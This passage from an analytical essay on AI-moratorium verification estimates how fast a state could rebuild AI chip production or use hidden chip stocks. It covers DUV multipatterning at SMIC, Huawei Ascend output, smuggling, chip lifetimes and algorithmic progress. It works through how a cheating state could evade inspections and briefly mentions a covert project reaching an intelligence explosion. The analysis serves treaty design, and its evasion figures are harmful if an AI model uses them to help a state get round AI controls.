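| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: fabs lost | 2–3 years | 3–5 years | Rapidus and TSMC schedules; ASML's output plans; at least three years for all of Taiwan's output (BCG and SIA) | How much time a wartime effort saves |
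| B: equipment makers lost too | 5–8 years | 10–15 years | 127 EUV machines in use eight years after the first production machine (Hofman) | 3–5 years to make the first new machines |
| C: rebuilding starts within about five years of dismantling | 7–13 years | 12–20 years | 9–11 years from China's 2019 start to its target dates (Reuters) | How many former staff return; how much the missing spare parts matter |
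| C: rebuilding starts after a generation | 9–16 years | 15–25 years | ASML's 13 years to a pre-production machine and 22 to products (Hofman) | How much a second builder saves |

No source gives a total for case B or C. In case B, the first machines would take three to five years because the companies would have to build factories, remake their own polishing and measuring equipment, and then make the mirrors. Installing the machines, running test wafers and making the chips would add one and a half to three years.

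For case C, China's 9 to 11 years cover only the time to working chips, so making 29,000 good processors would add a year or two. A coalition that got most of the former staff back could be faster, so the range starts at seven years. The last row starts with ASML's 13 years, adds as much as three for the fab, and subtracts as much as seven because the builders would know that the method works.

A commenter in the online discussion of Plan S claimed that rebuilding and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years. That estimate fits only case C. For a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, the lower half of the range is plausible, but the upper half is hard to support because the commenter assumed everyone would be rushing. Twenty years becomes plausible if "cutting-edge" means a system that needs millions of chips, because the state would then have to rebuild much of the industry, not just one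 production line. The estimate also assumes a very thorough dismantling. If the equipment makers' staff and drawings survived, the first large training run could come in five to eight years, and a state that still had DUV machines might not need to rebuild EUV.

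## Falling back on older processes

TSMC made the A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, without EUV lithography. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100s. An A100 does about a third as many operations per second as an H100, so a state that fell back on such chips would need about three times as many chips. But it would not need EUV machines, which account for most of the delay in cases B and C.

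### How DUV machines print 7 nm chips

Names like "7 nm" and "5 nm" are labels for generations of chips and don't match any dimension on the chip. The limit on a lithography machine is the smallest pitch it can print, where pitch is the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. A single DUV exposure can print a pitch of about 80 nanometres at best, according to figures in Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*. The finest wires in China's most advanced process have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres.

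Chipmakers close this gap in two ways. They can print and etch half the lines, then print the other half in between. Or they can coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and remove the line, which leaves two thin walls. Repeating this gives four. According to imec's *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL*, the fourfold version needs one lithography step plus extra deposition and etching. Much of the fine detail therefore comes from deposition and etching machines rather than the lithography machine.

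*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. They concluded that SMIC prints lines 128 nanometres apart and turns them into transistor parts 32 nanometres apart. Its process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, a late version of 7 nm that uses some EUV. They think SMIC's next process could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm without EUV, but would be a harder step than the last one.

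In 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie expected SMIC to reach 5 nm by 2025 or 2026. SMIC's N+3 process arrived on time, but TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found it much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

The extra steps make chips more expensive, slow production and reduce the share of chips that work. The critical wiring layers of a 7 nm chip need three DUV exposures where EUV needs one, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*. Each exposure must line up almost perfectly with the others. The 2023 estimate was that 5 nm chips would cost about 20% more to process without EUV, before counting defective ones. That increase would hardly deter a government. The delay is more serious. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into packaged AI processors, against about three months for similar processes at TSMC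 (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*).

SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of chips that work. Epoch AI assumes 70% for a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, so the chance that a chip escapes them shrinks exponentially with its area:

yield ≈ e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

A 70% yield at that size implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips, about the size of an H100, would work, compared with 35% of chips half that size. This is probably why Huawei shrank the pieces of silicon in its Ascend AI processors from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. It puts two of the smaller pieces in each package.

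### What Huawei makes in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The last column of the table breaks that total down by chip, using Epoch AI's estimate that an Ascend 950 is half as fast as an H100.

| Processor | Units | Memory | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
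| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Many 910Cs contain silicon that Huawei obtained from TSMC through a shell company, so they are poor evidence of what SMIC can do. The two 950 models, which depend much more on SMIC, total about 540,000 H100-equivalents.

Nvidia will make about 23 million in the same year. Its B300 is nearly seven times as fast as an Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. This gap matters a great deal for competition between the United States and China but much less for a moratorium, because one year's output of the 950 would provide more than 18 times the 29,000 H100-equivalents needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

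These figures compare peak speeds, which make Huawei's chips look better than they are in practice. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones to run the finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips to run its models. A government with only Ascend chips would have to fix the training software, and nobody has shown how long that takes. Huawei is also trying to improve the hardware, and has brought the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

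Memory limits Huawei's output more than lithography does. At a 35% yield, a year's supply of Ascend 950 chips would take about 3,600 wafers a month. Estimates of China's advanced capacity vary, but all are far higher than that. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* put it below 20,000 wafers a month in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had forecast 60,000 a month for SMIC alone in 2026. Some of those wafers go to phones and to rivals such as Cambricon, which wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*).

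Patel, Kourabi and colleagues also expected Chinese memory makers to supply enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026. They wrote that Huawei could not make even a million without more foreign HBM. They were about right on Chinese HBM, but Huawei is on course to pass a million. It still had some foreign HBM, and it designed the 950PR to work without any foreign HBM. The 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, so it is poor at generating text but reasonably good at work that is mostly arithmetic, which includes much of training.

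### How many wafers 100,000 H100-equivalents take

Suppose a state has a working 7 nm plant without EUV and wants 100,000 H100-equivalents. The assumptions are:

- Each chip has a third of an H100's performance, so the state needs 300,000 chips.
- A wafer has about 60 chip sites, and 30% of the chips work, which gives 18 good chips per wafer.
- The plant processes 20,000 wafers a month.

The state then needs about 16,700 wafers (300,000 ÷ 18), which is 25 days of output. The smaller target of 29,000 H100-equivalents requires about 4,800 wafers, or one week of output.

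The yield is the weakest assumption. If only 12% of the chips worked, the larger order would take 42,000 wafers, or two months of the plant's output. But a sensible designer would avoid such large chips. With Huawei's layout of two smaller pieces per package, a 35% yield and half an H100's speed, the order would take only about 8,000 wafers. Production would take weeks in every case, so the plant's capacity would not be the bottleneck.

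| Requirement for 300,000 chips | Effect | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passage through the plant | First chips after 8 months | JP Morgan's estimate for SMIC |
| Packaging | 20,800 wafers instead of 16,700 | One package in five fails |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4–15 months of Chinese supply | Each chip needs as much as a 950DT |
| Power | About 170 megawatts | 2.5 times the energy of Nvidia's B200 racks |

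The range for memory is wide because production is growing so fast. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 averages 20,000 chips' worth a month, but the Chinese memory lines should be running at about four times that rate by the end of the year. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. Since the state could make memory and processors at the same time, it would have enough chips for the smaller target after about 8 to 10 months, and all 300,000 after 9 to 20 months.

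Packaging should be less of an obstacle for China than for most countries, because foreign chip companies have outsourced packaging to it for decades. Power isn't a serious obstacle there either. Rhodium Group puts the energy penalty for Huawei's 384-chip cluster at 2.5-fold, but still expects China to have ample electricity for its data centers in 2030.

If the software works, a state that meets the smaller target and then trains for 100 days would have a forbidden model about a year after the decision. In case B, the chips alone for that target would take five to eight years. An agreement that dismantled only EUV-based production would therefore gain about a year against a state with a plant like SMIC's, however long EUV took to rebuild.

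### How far back dismantling would have to reach

Companies other than SMIC could also use this route. TSMC once made more than 100,000 7 nm wafers a month with ASML's 1980i, an immersion DUV machine, and Intel used the same series for its equivalent process. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to its Chinese rival Hua Hong on government orders. Hua Hong should be making several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Even at 3,000 a month, about seven weeks of output would meet the smaller target. The 31 fabs that own EUV machines also print most of their layers with DUV, so if an agreement removed only the EUV machines, their owners could convert the remaining equipment to this route.

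Closing every 7 nm line would still leave the 28 nm plants. Patel, Ahmad and Xie say most of the etching, deposition and inspection machines for 7 nm also work at 28 nm, and they accused SMIC of buying machines "for 28 nm" and using them for 7 nm. A company might convert a 28 nm plant in one to two years if it already had the recipe, but could need three years if it didn't, about as long as SMIC took to get from 14 nm to 7 nm.

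There doesn't seem to be a published count of the plants that could do this, but the number of machines gives a rough idea. ASML has sold well over a thousand immersion DUV machines. According to the 2023 article, SMIC's first 7 nm fab would have 15 of them, enough to support 30,000 wafers a month. If half of ASML's machines are in plants that make processors and similar chips, they could equip more than 30 fabs of that size. A cheater would need only one suitable plant, and a reasonable guess is that there are several dozen.

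| What the agreement removes | What could still make AI chips | Time to 29,000 H100-equivalents | Who would bear most of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV machines | 7 nm lines using DUV | 8–10 months | Makers of the newest phones and computers |
| All 7 nm lines as well | Converted 28 nm plants | 2–4 years | Nearly all phone makers, some carmakers |
| All immersion DUV machines | Plants with older DUV machines, very inefficiently | Longer, until someone rebuilds immersion machines | Makers of cars, industrial equipment and memory |

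The times in the last two rows are judgments that assume packaging and memory lines survive or are restored while the plant is being converted. That is unlikely in the last row, because modern memory plants also use immersion machines. Even without conversion, a 28 nm plant could make useful AI chips. Google's first AI chip, from 2015, used a 28 nm process and did about a twentieth as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100. It could run models but not train them, so a 28 nm training chip would need a different design and would probably be slower.

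Phone makers would suffer first. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with its own Kirin processors since 2023 (Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*), and SMIC makes the current processors on its 7 nm lines. Cheap phones would be affected too, because even a $100 phone may contain a chip made on TSMC's N6. If 28 nm were the best process left, new phones would be about as fast as those of 2013.

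Carmakers could do without 7 nm for most parts, but not for the computers that run driver assistance. Losing 28 nm would hurt them much more. Rhodium Group describes it as a cheap, long-lived process for wireless chips and for the microcontrollers in cars and industrial machines. China is investing especially heavily in 28 nm and already produces 40% of the world's older kinds of chips, so it would be giving up a lot.

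Most pacemakers, infusion pumps and patient monitors use simple chips from still older processes and could remain in production. CT and MRI scanners need faster processors to turn measurements into images. Manufacturers would have to redesign the scanners around slower parts and get regulators to approve the changes, which could take years.

An agreement could spare these industries by keeping the 28 nm plants open and removing what AI needs most, most obviously HBM, which phones and cars hardly use. But AI chips can be designed without HBM, as the 950PR shows, and makers of ordinary memory could relearn how to stack chips. China's main memory maker had very little HBM production at the start of 2026 and should have a substantial amount by the end of the year, so removing HBM might add a year or two of delay.

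Spare parts are another possible limit. Rhodium Group expects SMIC's machines to degrade and eventually fail if foreign suppliers stop servicing them. In cases B and C those suppliers would be gone, so the DUV route would slowly close by itself. But the plants that make chips for cars would wear out in the same way, so governments would probably keep a company running to service them. That company would employ the people best placed to build new lithography machines.

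## Counting the chips that survive

Dismantling every chip plant would still leave the chips already made. Krueger wants governments to buy those up too, but a state that meant to cheat would keep some back. If it kept enough, it could train a forbidden system without rebuilding any plants.

### The world's stock in late 2026

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Only 12 to 16 million were running, because installation takes months. The stock tripled during 2025, and growth has since slowed to 2.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* as of November 2026. At that rate, the 20 million would grow to about 50 million by the end of 2026, with perhaps 30 to 40 million running.

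Sales figures give a similar total. The computing power that designers sell each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025 would become about 33 million in 2026. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million of these and Huawei 0.9 million, so Google, Amazon and AMD would have to supply the other 9 million. That is plausible, since Broadcom supplied Google with chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter alone.

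The true total could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 65 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its intervals span a factor of two. It also covers only the five largest designers and doesn't subtract retired chips.

Customs records show roughly where the chips are. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

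| Location | Share since 2022 | H100-equivalents, if the total is 50 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 72% | 36 million |
| China | About 10% | 5 million |
| Everywhere else | About 18% | 9 million |

The Chinese figure may be too high. China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, and Huawei is adding less than a million in 2026, so reaching 5 million would take another 2 million or so from imports, smuggling and smaller Chinese makers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China at 15% of the performance of the large systems in its dataset and the United States at 75%.

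Ownership is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That should make it easier to draw up an inventory, because five companies' records would cover most of it. But the chips outside those companies amount to well over 10 million H100-equivalents, and a cheater would need only a tiny fraction of them.

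### How many chips could escape a count

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, relies on the United States and China finding nearly all of each other's chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), most AI chips are in giant data centers, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a whole power plant produces. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other firms. The project expects this to locate 98.5% of existing chips.

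That figure is based on the project's estimate that a competent Chinese diversion effort, starting a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, which normally leaves a one-in-ten chance of a larger diversion. The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. So 98.5% is close to the pessimistic end of the project's range, but it is not a worst case.

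The interval doesn't support Astral Codex Ten's further claim that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection. The interval is a share of the world's computing power, and China has only about a tenth of that. If 1.4% of the world total were diverted, all of it from China's stock, inspectors could be missing about 14% of China's chips.

By the same arithmetic, the United States could hide chips more easily than China could. Hiding 500,000 H100-equivalents would mean concealing a tenth of China's stock but only about 1.4% of the American stock.

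With a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, the interval runs from 50,000 to 700,000. In the scenario, the secret project has roughly 500,000. In the online discussion of the plan, one participant cited a median estimate of 1.5 million, and a reply added that this did not yet allow for detection. The larger number makes sense for a later deal. The middle of the interval, on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.4% of the world stock, which would be 1.5 million chips if the stock were 400 million. At present growth, the stock would reach that size in early 2029. Each year that governments put off an agreement would multiply the hidden stock by about 2.6, even if inspectors caught the same share.

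Smuggling is the best available check on these numbers, and it is not reassuring. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. Even the low end is about 1.5% of the world total, slightly above the top of the AI Futures Project's interval.

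The comparison is somewhat unfair to the project. The smugglers had several years, and they faced customs officers and prosecutors rather than two governments searching together. Smuggled chips also aren't necessarily hidden once they arrive, and much of the evidence comes from public indictments, so American investigators found some of the trade. Even after all that attention, the high estimate is more than five times the low one. Epoch AI notes that its figures are somewhat higher than those of two other groups, although the ranges overlap. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip China had obtained by any means, and also made an estimate based on what the country's AI models would need. Both kinds of outside estimate are far too rough to reveal a missing 1%.

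Inspectors would need records of individual chips, but those records have gaps. Nvidia and its competitors often deliver to companies that assemble servers, so a chip designer's books may not show who installed the chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world's computing power to "other" customers. It doesn't track location, and Epoch AI's separate list of large data centers covers less than half of the world's stock. Governments should do much better, because they could demand utility bills, tax records and resale contracts that researchers never see. They would still depend on a cheater's own records for some chips. Nvidia's customer list wouldn't help them find Huawei chips, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found had overtaken Nvidia's as China's main source of AI computing power on paper.

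Old chips may be the hardest to trace. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s in 2022, or 220,000 H100-equivalents. These chips are now a tiny share of the world total, and their owners have good reason to replace them with faster ones. Someone who collected fewer than half of them would have 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain. Given the smuggling record, a cautious planner should probably assume that a determined state could withhold 1% or 2% of the world's chips if the deal gave it a year's notice.

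### What a hidden stock could train

Suppose a state has kept 100,000 H100-equivalents. This is about the size of Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI puts at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. It is also about as much as OpenAI was using for all its work at the end of 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate. At 40% of peak speed, the number of operations in a year is:

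100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as large as the earlier example, would therefore take about nine and a half months, compared with one month for the smaller run.

| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | Where the number comes from | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | Low end of the interval, late-2026 stock | 2 months | 19 months | 16 years |
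| 100,000 | Central example | 1 month | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 500,000 | Plan A's scenario | 6 days | 2 months | 19 months |
| 700,000 | High end of the interval, late-2026 stock | 4 days | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| 1.5 million | Median cited for a later deal | 2 days | 3 weeks | 6 months |

These times assume that the project puts every chip into a single training run. Epoch AI found that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs. If the hidden project reserved half its chips for such work, the 10²⁷ run would take 19 months instead of nine and a half. But it would not have to serve customers, which took about half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025. Training entirely in an 8-bit format, at the same efficiency, would cut the nine and a half months to less than five.

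The project also needs somewhere to run the chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a data center typically draws about twice the combined rating of its chips, so 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts. Nvidia's newer B200s would need about 60% as much power for the same computing power. Either amount is small compared with what the giant sites that make up most of the world's capacity use, but it is as much as a large town uses. Dividing the chips among several sites would make each site less conspicuous but would slow communication between the chips.

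A state with 100,000 hidden chips could finish its 10²⁷ run in nine and a half months, which is shorter than nearly all the rebuild times. In an emergency, a state that could still buy machines would need two to three years to make its first 29,000 H100-equivalents on a new site, or five to eight years if the equipment makers were gone too. Even a working 7-nanometre plant in China would need eight to ten months to make that many. The 29,000 new chips would then need almost three more years to do the same run.

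Rebuilding would become the faster route only if the state had very few hidden chips. For a 10²⁷ FLOP run to take at least five years, the state could have no more than about 16,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.03% of the world's stock, so inspectors would have to account for 99.97% of all chips. If the dangerous system needed 10²⁸ FLOP, the limit would be ten times higher and inspectors would have to account for 99.7%. Both requirements are stricter than the 98.5% that Plan A expects.

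According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's designers calculate that a secret project with a hidden 1.5% would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. A 10²⁷ run would finish long before then, so they must be assuming that such a project needs far more than one large training run. One participant in the online discussion was more worried. If simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, as that participant assumed, each hidden H100 could simulate one brain, and 1.5 million of them would make a very large research staff. Nobody knows how to build such a simulation, but a covert project could use its chips to run copies of an existing AI model instead of training a new one. The table above leaves out that use.

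### How long the chips would last

People who write about AI treaties often assume that hidden chips wear out quickly. If they did, an agreement would only have to survive the first few years. The draft treaty mentioned earlier says AI chips typically last only a few years, and a common version of the claim is that most fail after about five. Epoch AI uses a typical lifespan of three to six years in its sales estimates, though its sales database describes the exact figures as controversial.

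Part of the confusion comes from treating obsolete chips as if they had broken. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. The chips mostly still worked at that point, but their owners had moved to newer ones that did more computation for the same money and electricity. Under a ban on new chips, owners would have no newer ones to move to, so a four-year-old chip would stay worth running until it broke.

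The most useful public figures on how often chips actually break come from Meta, which reported on 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times, and faults in their high-bandwidth memory interrupted it another 72 times. If each of these 220 faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 1.3% of its chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year.

That is probably too high for permanent losses, since technicians can often get a faulty chip working again by resetting it or repairing the server. The cluster was also fairly new, and electronics tend to fail more often when they are new or old than in between. No one seems to have published a failure rate for AI chips in storage. Chips that are switched off avoid the heat and current that cause most of the damage, so 1% a year is a reasonable guess if the owner keeps them dry.

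| Loss per year | Basis | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | 10²⁷ run after 10 years, from 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Guess for storage | 95% | 90% | 10.5 months |
| 3% | In use, if a third of Meta's faults were permanent | 86% | 74% | 13 months |
| 9% | In use, if all of them were | 62% | 39% | 24 months |
| 13% | Half the chips gone in 5 years | 50% | 25% | 38 months |

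For half of all chips to fail within five years, about 13% of those still working would have to fail each year. Meta's figures don't support that, even counting every fault as a dead chip. The claim could still be right if failures rise steeply with age. The industry has little experience of that, because chip designers sold nearly nine-tenths of today's computing power in 2025 and 2026. The A100s from 2022 are some of the oldest chips that AI companies still use in large numbers, and their failure rates over the next few years will show whether older chips fail much more often.

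Even if 9% failed each year, 100,000 chips running continuously would take 13 years to shrink to 29,000. A state that expected to cheat later would do better to store its chips in a warehouse, where most would probably outlast the agreement. To use them later, it would need working servers, network switches and cooling equipment. Apart from the fastest links between AI chips, these are ordinary products that other industries would still buy.

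Wear would matter more for the chips that an agreement allowed. If governments kept some AI chips running for permitted uses, such as medical research, and made no new ones, that stock would slowly shrink, while a hidden stock in storage would stay nearly the same size. If the permitted stock lost 9% of its chips a year and the hidden stock lost 1%, a hidden stock that began at 1% of the permitted stock's size would reach 2.3% after ten years. This effect is too small to change the balance between states, but it would slightly favour the cheater over time.

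### Phones, computers and gaming cards

A state without AI chips might try to use ordinary devices instead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that training one frontier model this way would tie up 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and a rough calculation supports this reasonably well. The central example needs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. If an average device can do 10¹² operations a second at its peak and manages a tenth of that in a training run, the project would need 400 million devices, or 5% of the world's roughly eight billion phones and computers.

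The main obstacle is probably communication, since data center links are hundreds or thousands of times faster than a home internet connection. Devices that had to wait for one another across a mobile network would be doing very well to reach a tenth of their peak speed. They would also have to run at full load for nine and a half months, and their owners would notice the heat and dead batteries within a day.

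Gaming cards are a much better substitute than phones because they descend from the same graphics processors as AI chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, has about a sixth of an H100's speed in the number format used in the central example. The project would need 600,000 cards if they ran as efficiently as H100s, but they would be less efficient because each has less than a third of an H100's memory and no fast link to other cards. If they were half as efficient, the project would need 1.2 million. The cards alone would then use about 540 megawatts, several times as much power as the H100s would.

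That would be a large and conspicuous project, but a government could attempt it, and the purchases themselves would look fairly innocent. Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its figures for Nvidia's AI chips, so the 50 million doesn't include them. An agreement that counted only data center chips would miss them too. Governments could close most of this gap by registering only the fastest cards, because anyone using cards half as fast would have to buy, power and connect twice as many. Governments would have to lower the cut-off over time if developers learned to train the same model with less computation.

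## Allowing for better algorithms

The training times calculated for hidden chips assume that a given model will always take as much computation to train as it does now. But developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. A stock of chips too small to train a dangerous system this year may therefore be large enough in a few years, even if nobody makes another chip.

### How fast training gets cheaper

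Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute two training methods need to reach the same level of capability. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the new one needs 10²⁵, the new one is three times as efficient. Most estimates use "algorithms" loosely and also count better training data.

It is hard to compare models from different years, because the tests that challenged the old ones are too easy for the new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty on the same scale, and chose the values that best explained the scores. They then related capability to training compute:

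capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k required groups of models that shared a training recipe and differed mainly in size. Only three groups had enough data, all from the Llama series, with four models in each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

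This number is based on only twelve models. Two of the Llama groups give factors of four and five, but the third gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The method also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which may well be wrong.

Other estimates vary just as widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper also led by Ho, put progress at about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to AI development. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the least compute anyone had used to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the post objected that the result depends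 on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison.

The newest evidence comes from the companies. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents could do that much computation in a month.

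Anthropic's claim that it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP fits its belief that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but is also a reason for stricter regulation. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wants the legal definition of a large model lowered from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP and expects this to affect Anthropic more than most, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the figure very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more, and worked with a guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0. The hidden stock of chips could complete even a training run of that size in only three months.

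Progress may also have sped up. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and OpenAI has published it for 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests this happened because OpenAI, after struggling for two years to scale up pretraining, applied two years of research at once and moved on to larger runs. If so, the long-run average is a better guide than the recent jump.

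### A fixed stock and a falling requirement

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ gᵗ

Over five years, the computation required falls by a factor of 32 if g = 2 and about 7,800 if g = 6. A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would then need 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at g = 2, which 2,500 H100s could perform in a year. At g = 6 it would need 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which ten H100s could perform in the same time. That is less than half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and nobody knows whether so little computation could ever produce such a model. The formula sets no minimum on the computation required, so its results become less believable the further ahead it is applied.

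If a run would take eight years with today's methods, a hidden project should wait for better ones. It finishes soonest if it starts when the run would take 1 ÷ ln(g) years, which is about 7 months at g = 6 and 17 months at g = 2. The table gives the total time for 100,000 H100-equivalents, including any waiting.

| Compute needed with today's methods | No progress | g = 2 | g = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
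| 10²⁷ FLOP | 9.5 months | 9.5 months | 9 months |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 8 years | 3.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 79 years | 7.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 790 years | 10.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 7,900 years | 13.9 years | 5.9 years |

The rebuild time stops mattering once the hidden chips can train the dangerous system before the first new chips exist. In case C, with the equipment makers dismantled and their teams dispersed, the first 29,000 new chips would take at least 7 years and perhaps 13. At g = 6, the hidden chips finish first in every row of the table. At g = 2, they finish well ahead for systems that need up to 10²⁸ FLOP, and rebuilding becomes competitive at around 10²⁹. So a long rebuild time protects an agreement only if the dangerous system needs far more compute than today's largest training runs and algorithms improve slowly.

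Finding more of the hidden chips would delay the project, but better algorithms would limit the delay. If inspectors found nine-tenths of the chips, a project to train one of the larger systems in the table would have to wait for the computation required to fall by another factor of ten. That takes 3.3 years at g = 2 but only 1.3 years at g = 6. A 10²⁷ run could start almost at once, and losing chips would delay it proportionally more.

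Better algorithms shorten the rebuilding route too. After ten years at g = 2, each new chip would do the work of about 1,000 of today's, so the first 29,000 would match 30 million of today's chips, more than half of the present world stock. A state could then stop after the first production line instead of restoring anything like TSMC's present output, which could take 20 years in case C.

### Would progress continue without new chips?

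All these estimates of g come from years when the supply of chips was growing quickly. Under a ban on new chips, g would probably be lower, because researchers need chips to find improvements and many improvements help only in large training runs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 paper had estimated for 2012 to 2023. The researchers trained small language models with and without the best-known improvements of the period. The separate gains, multiplied together, implied that a modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older design used for comparison, but the measured figure was only 7.9 times. The total gain was still below 100-fold after they included published estimates for the improvements they hadn't tested.

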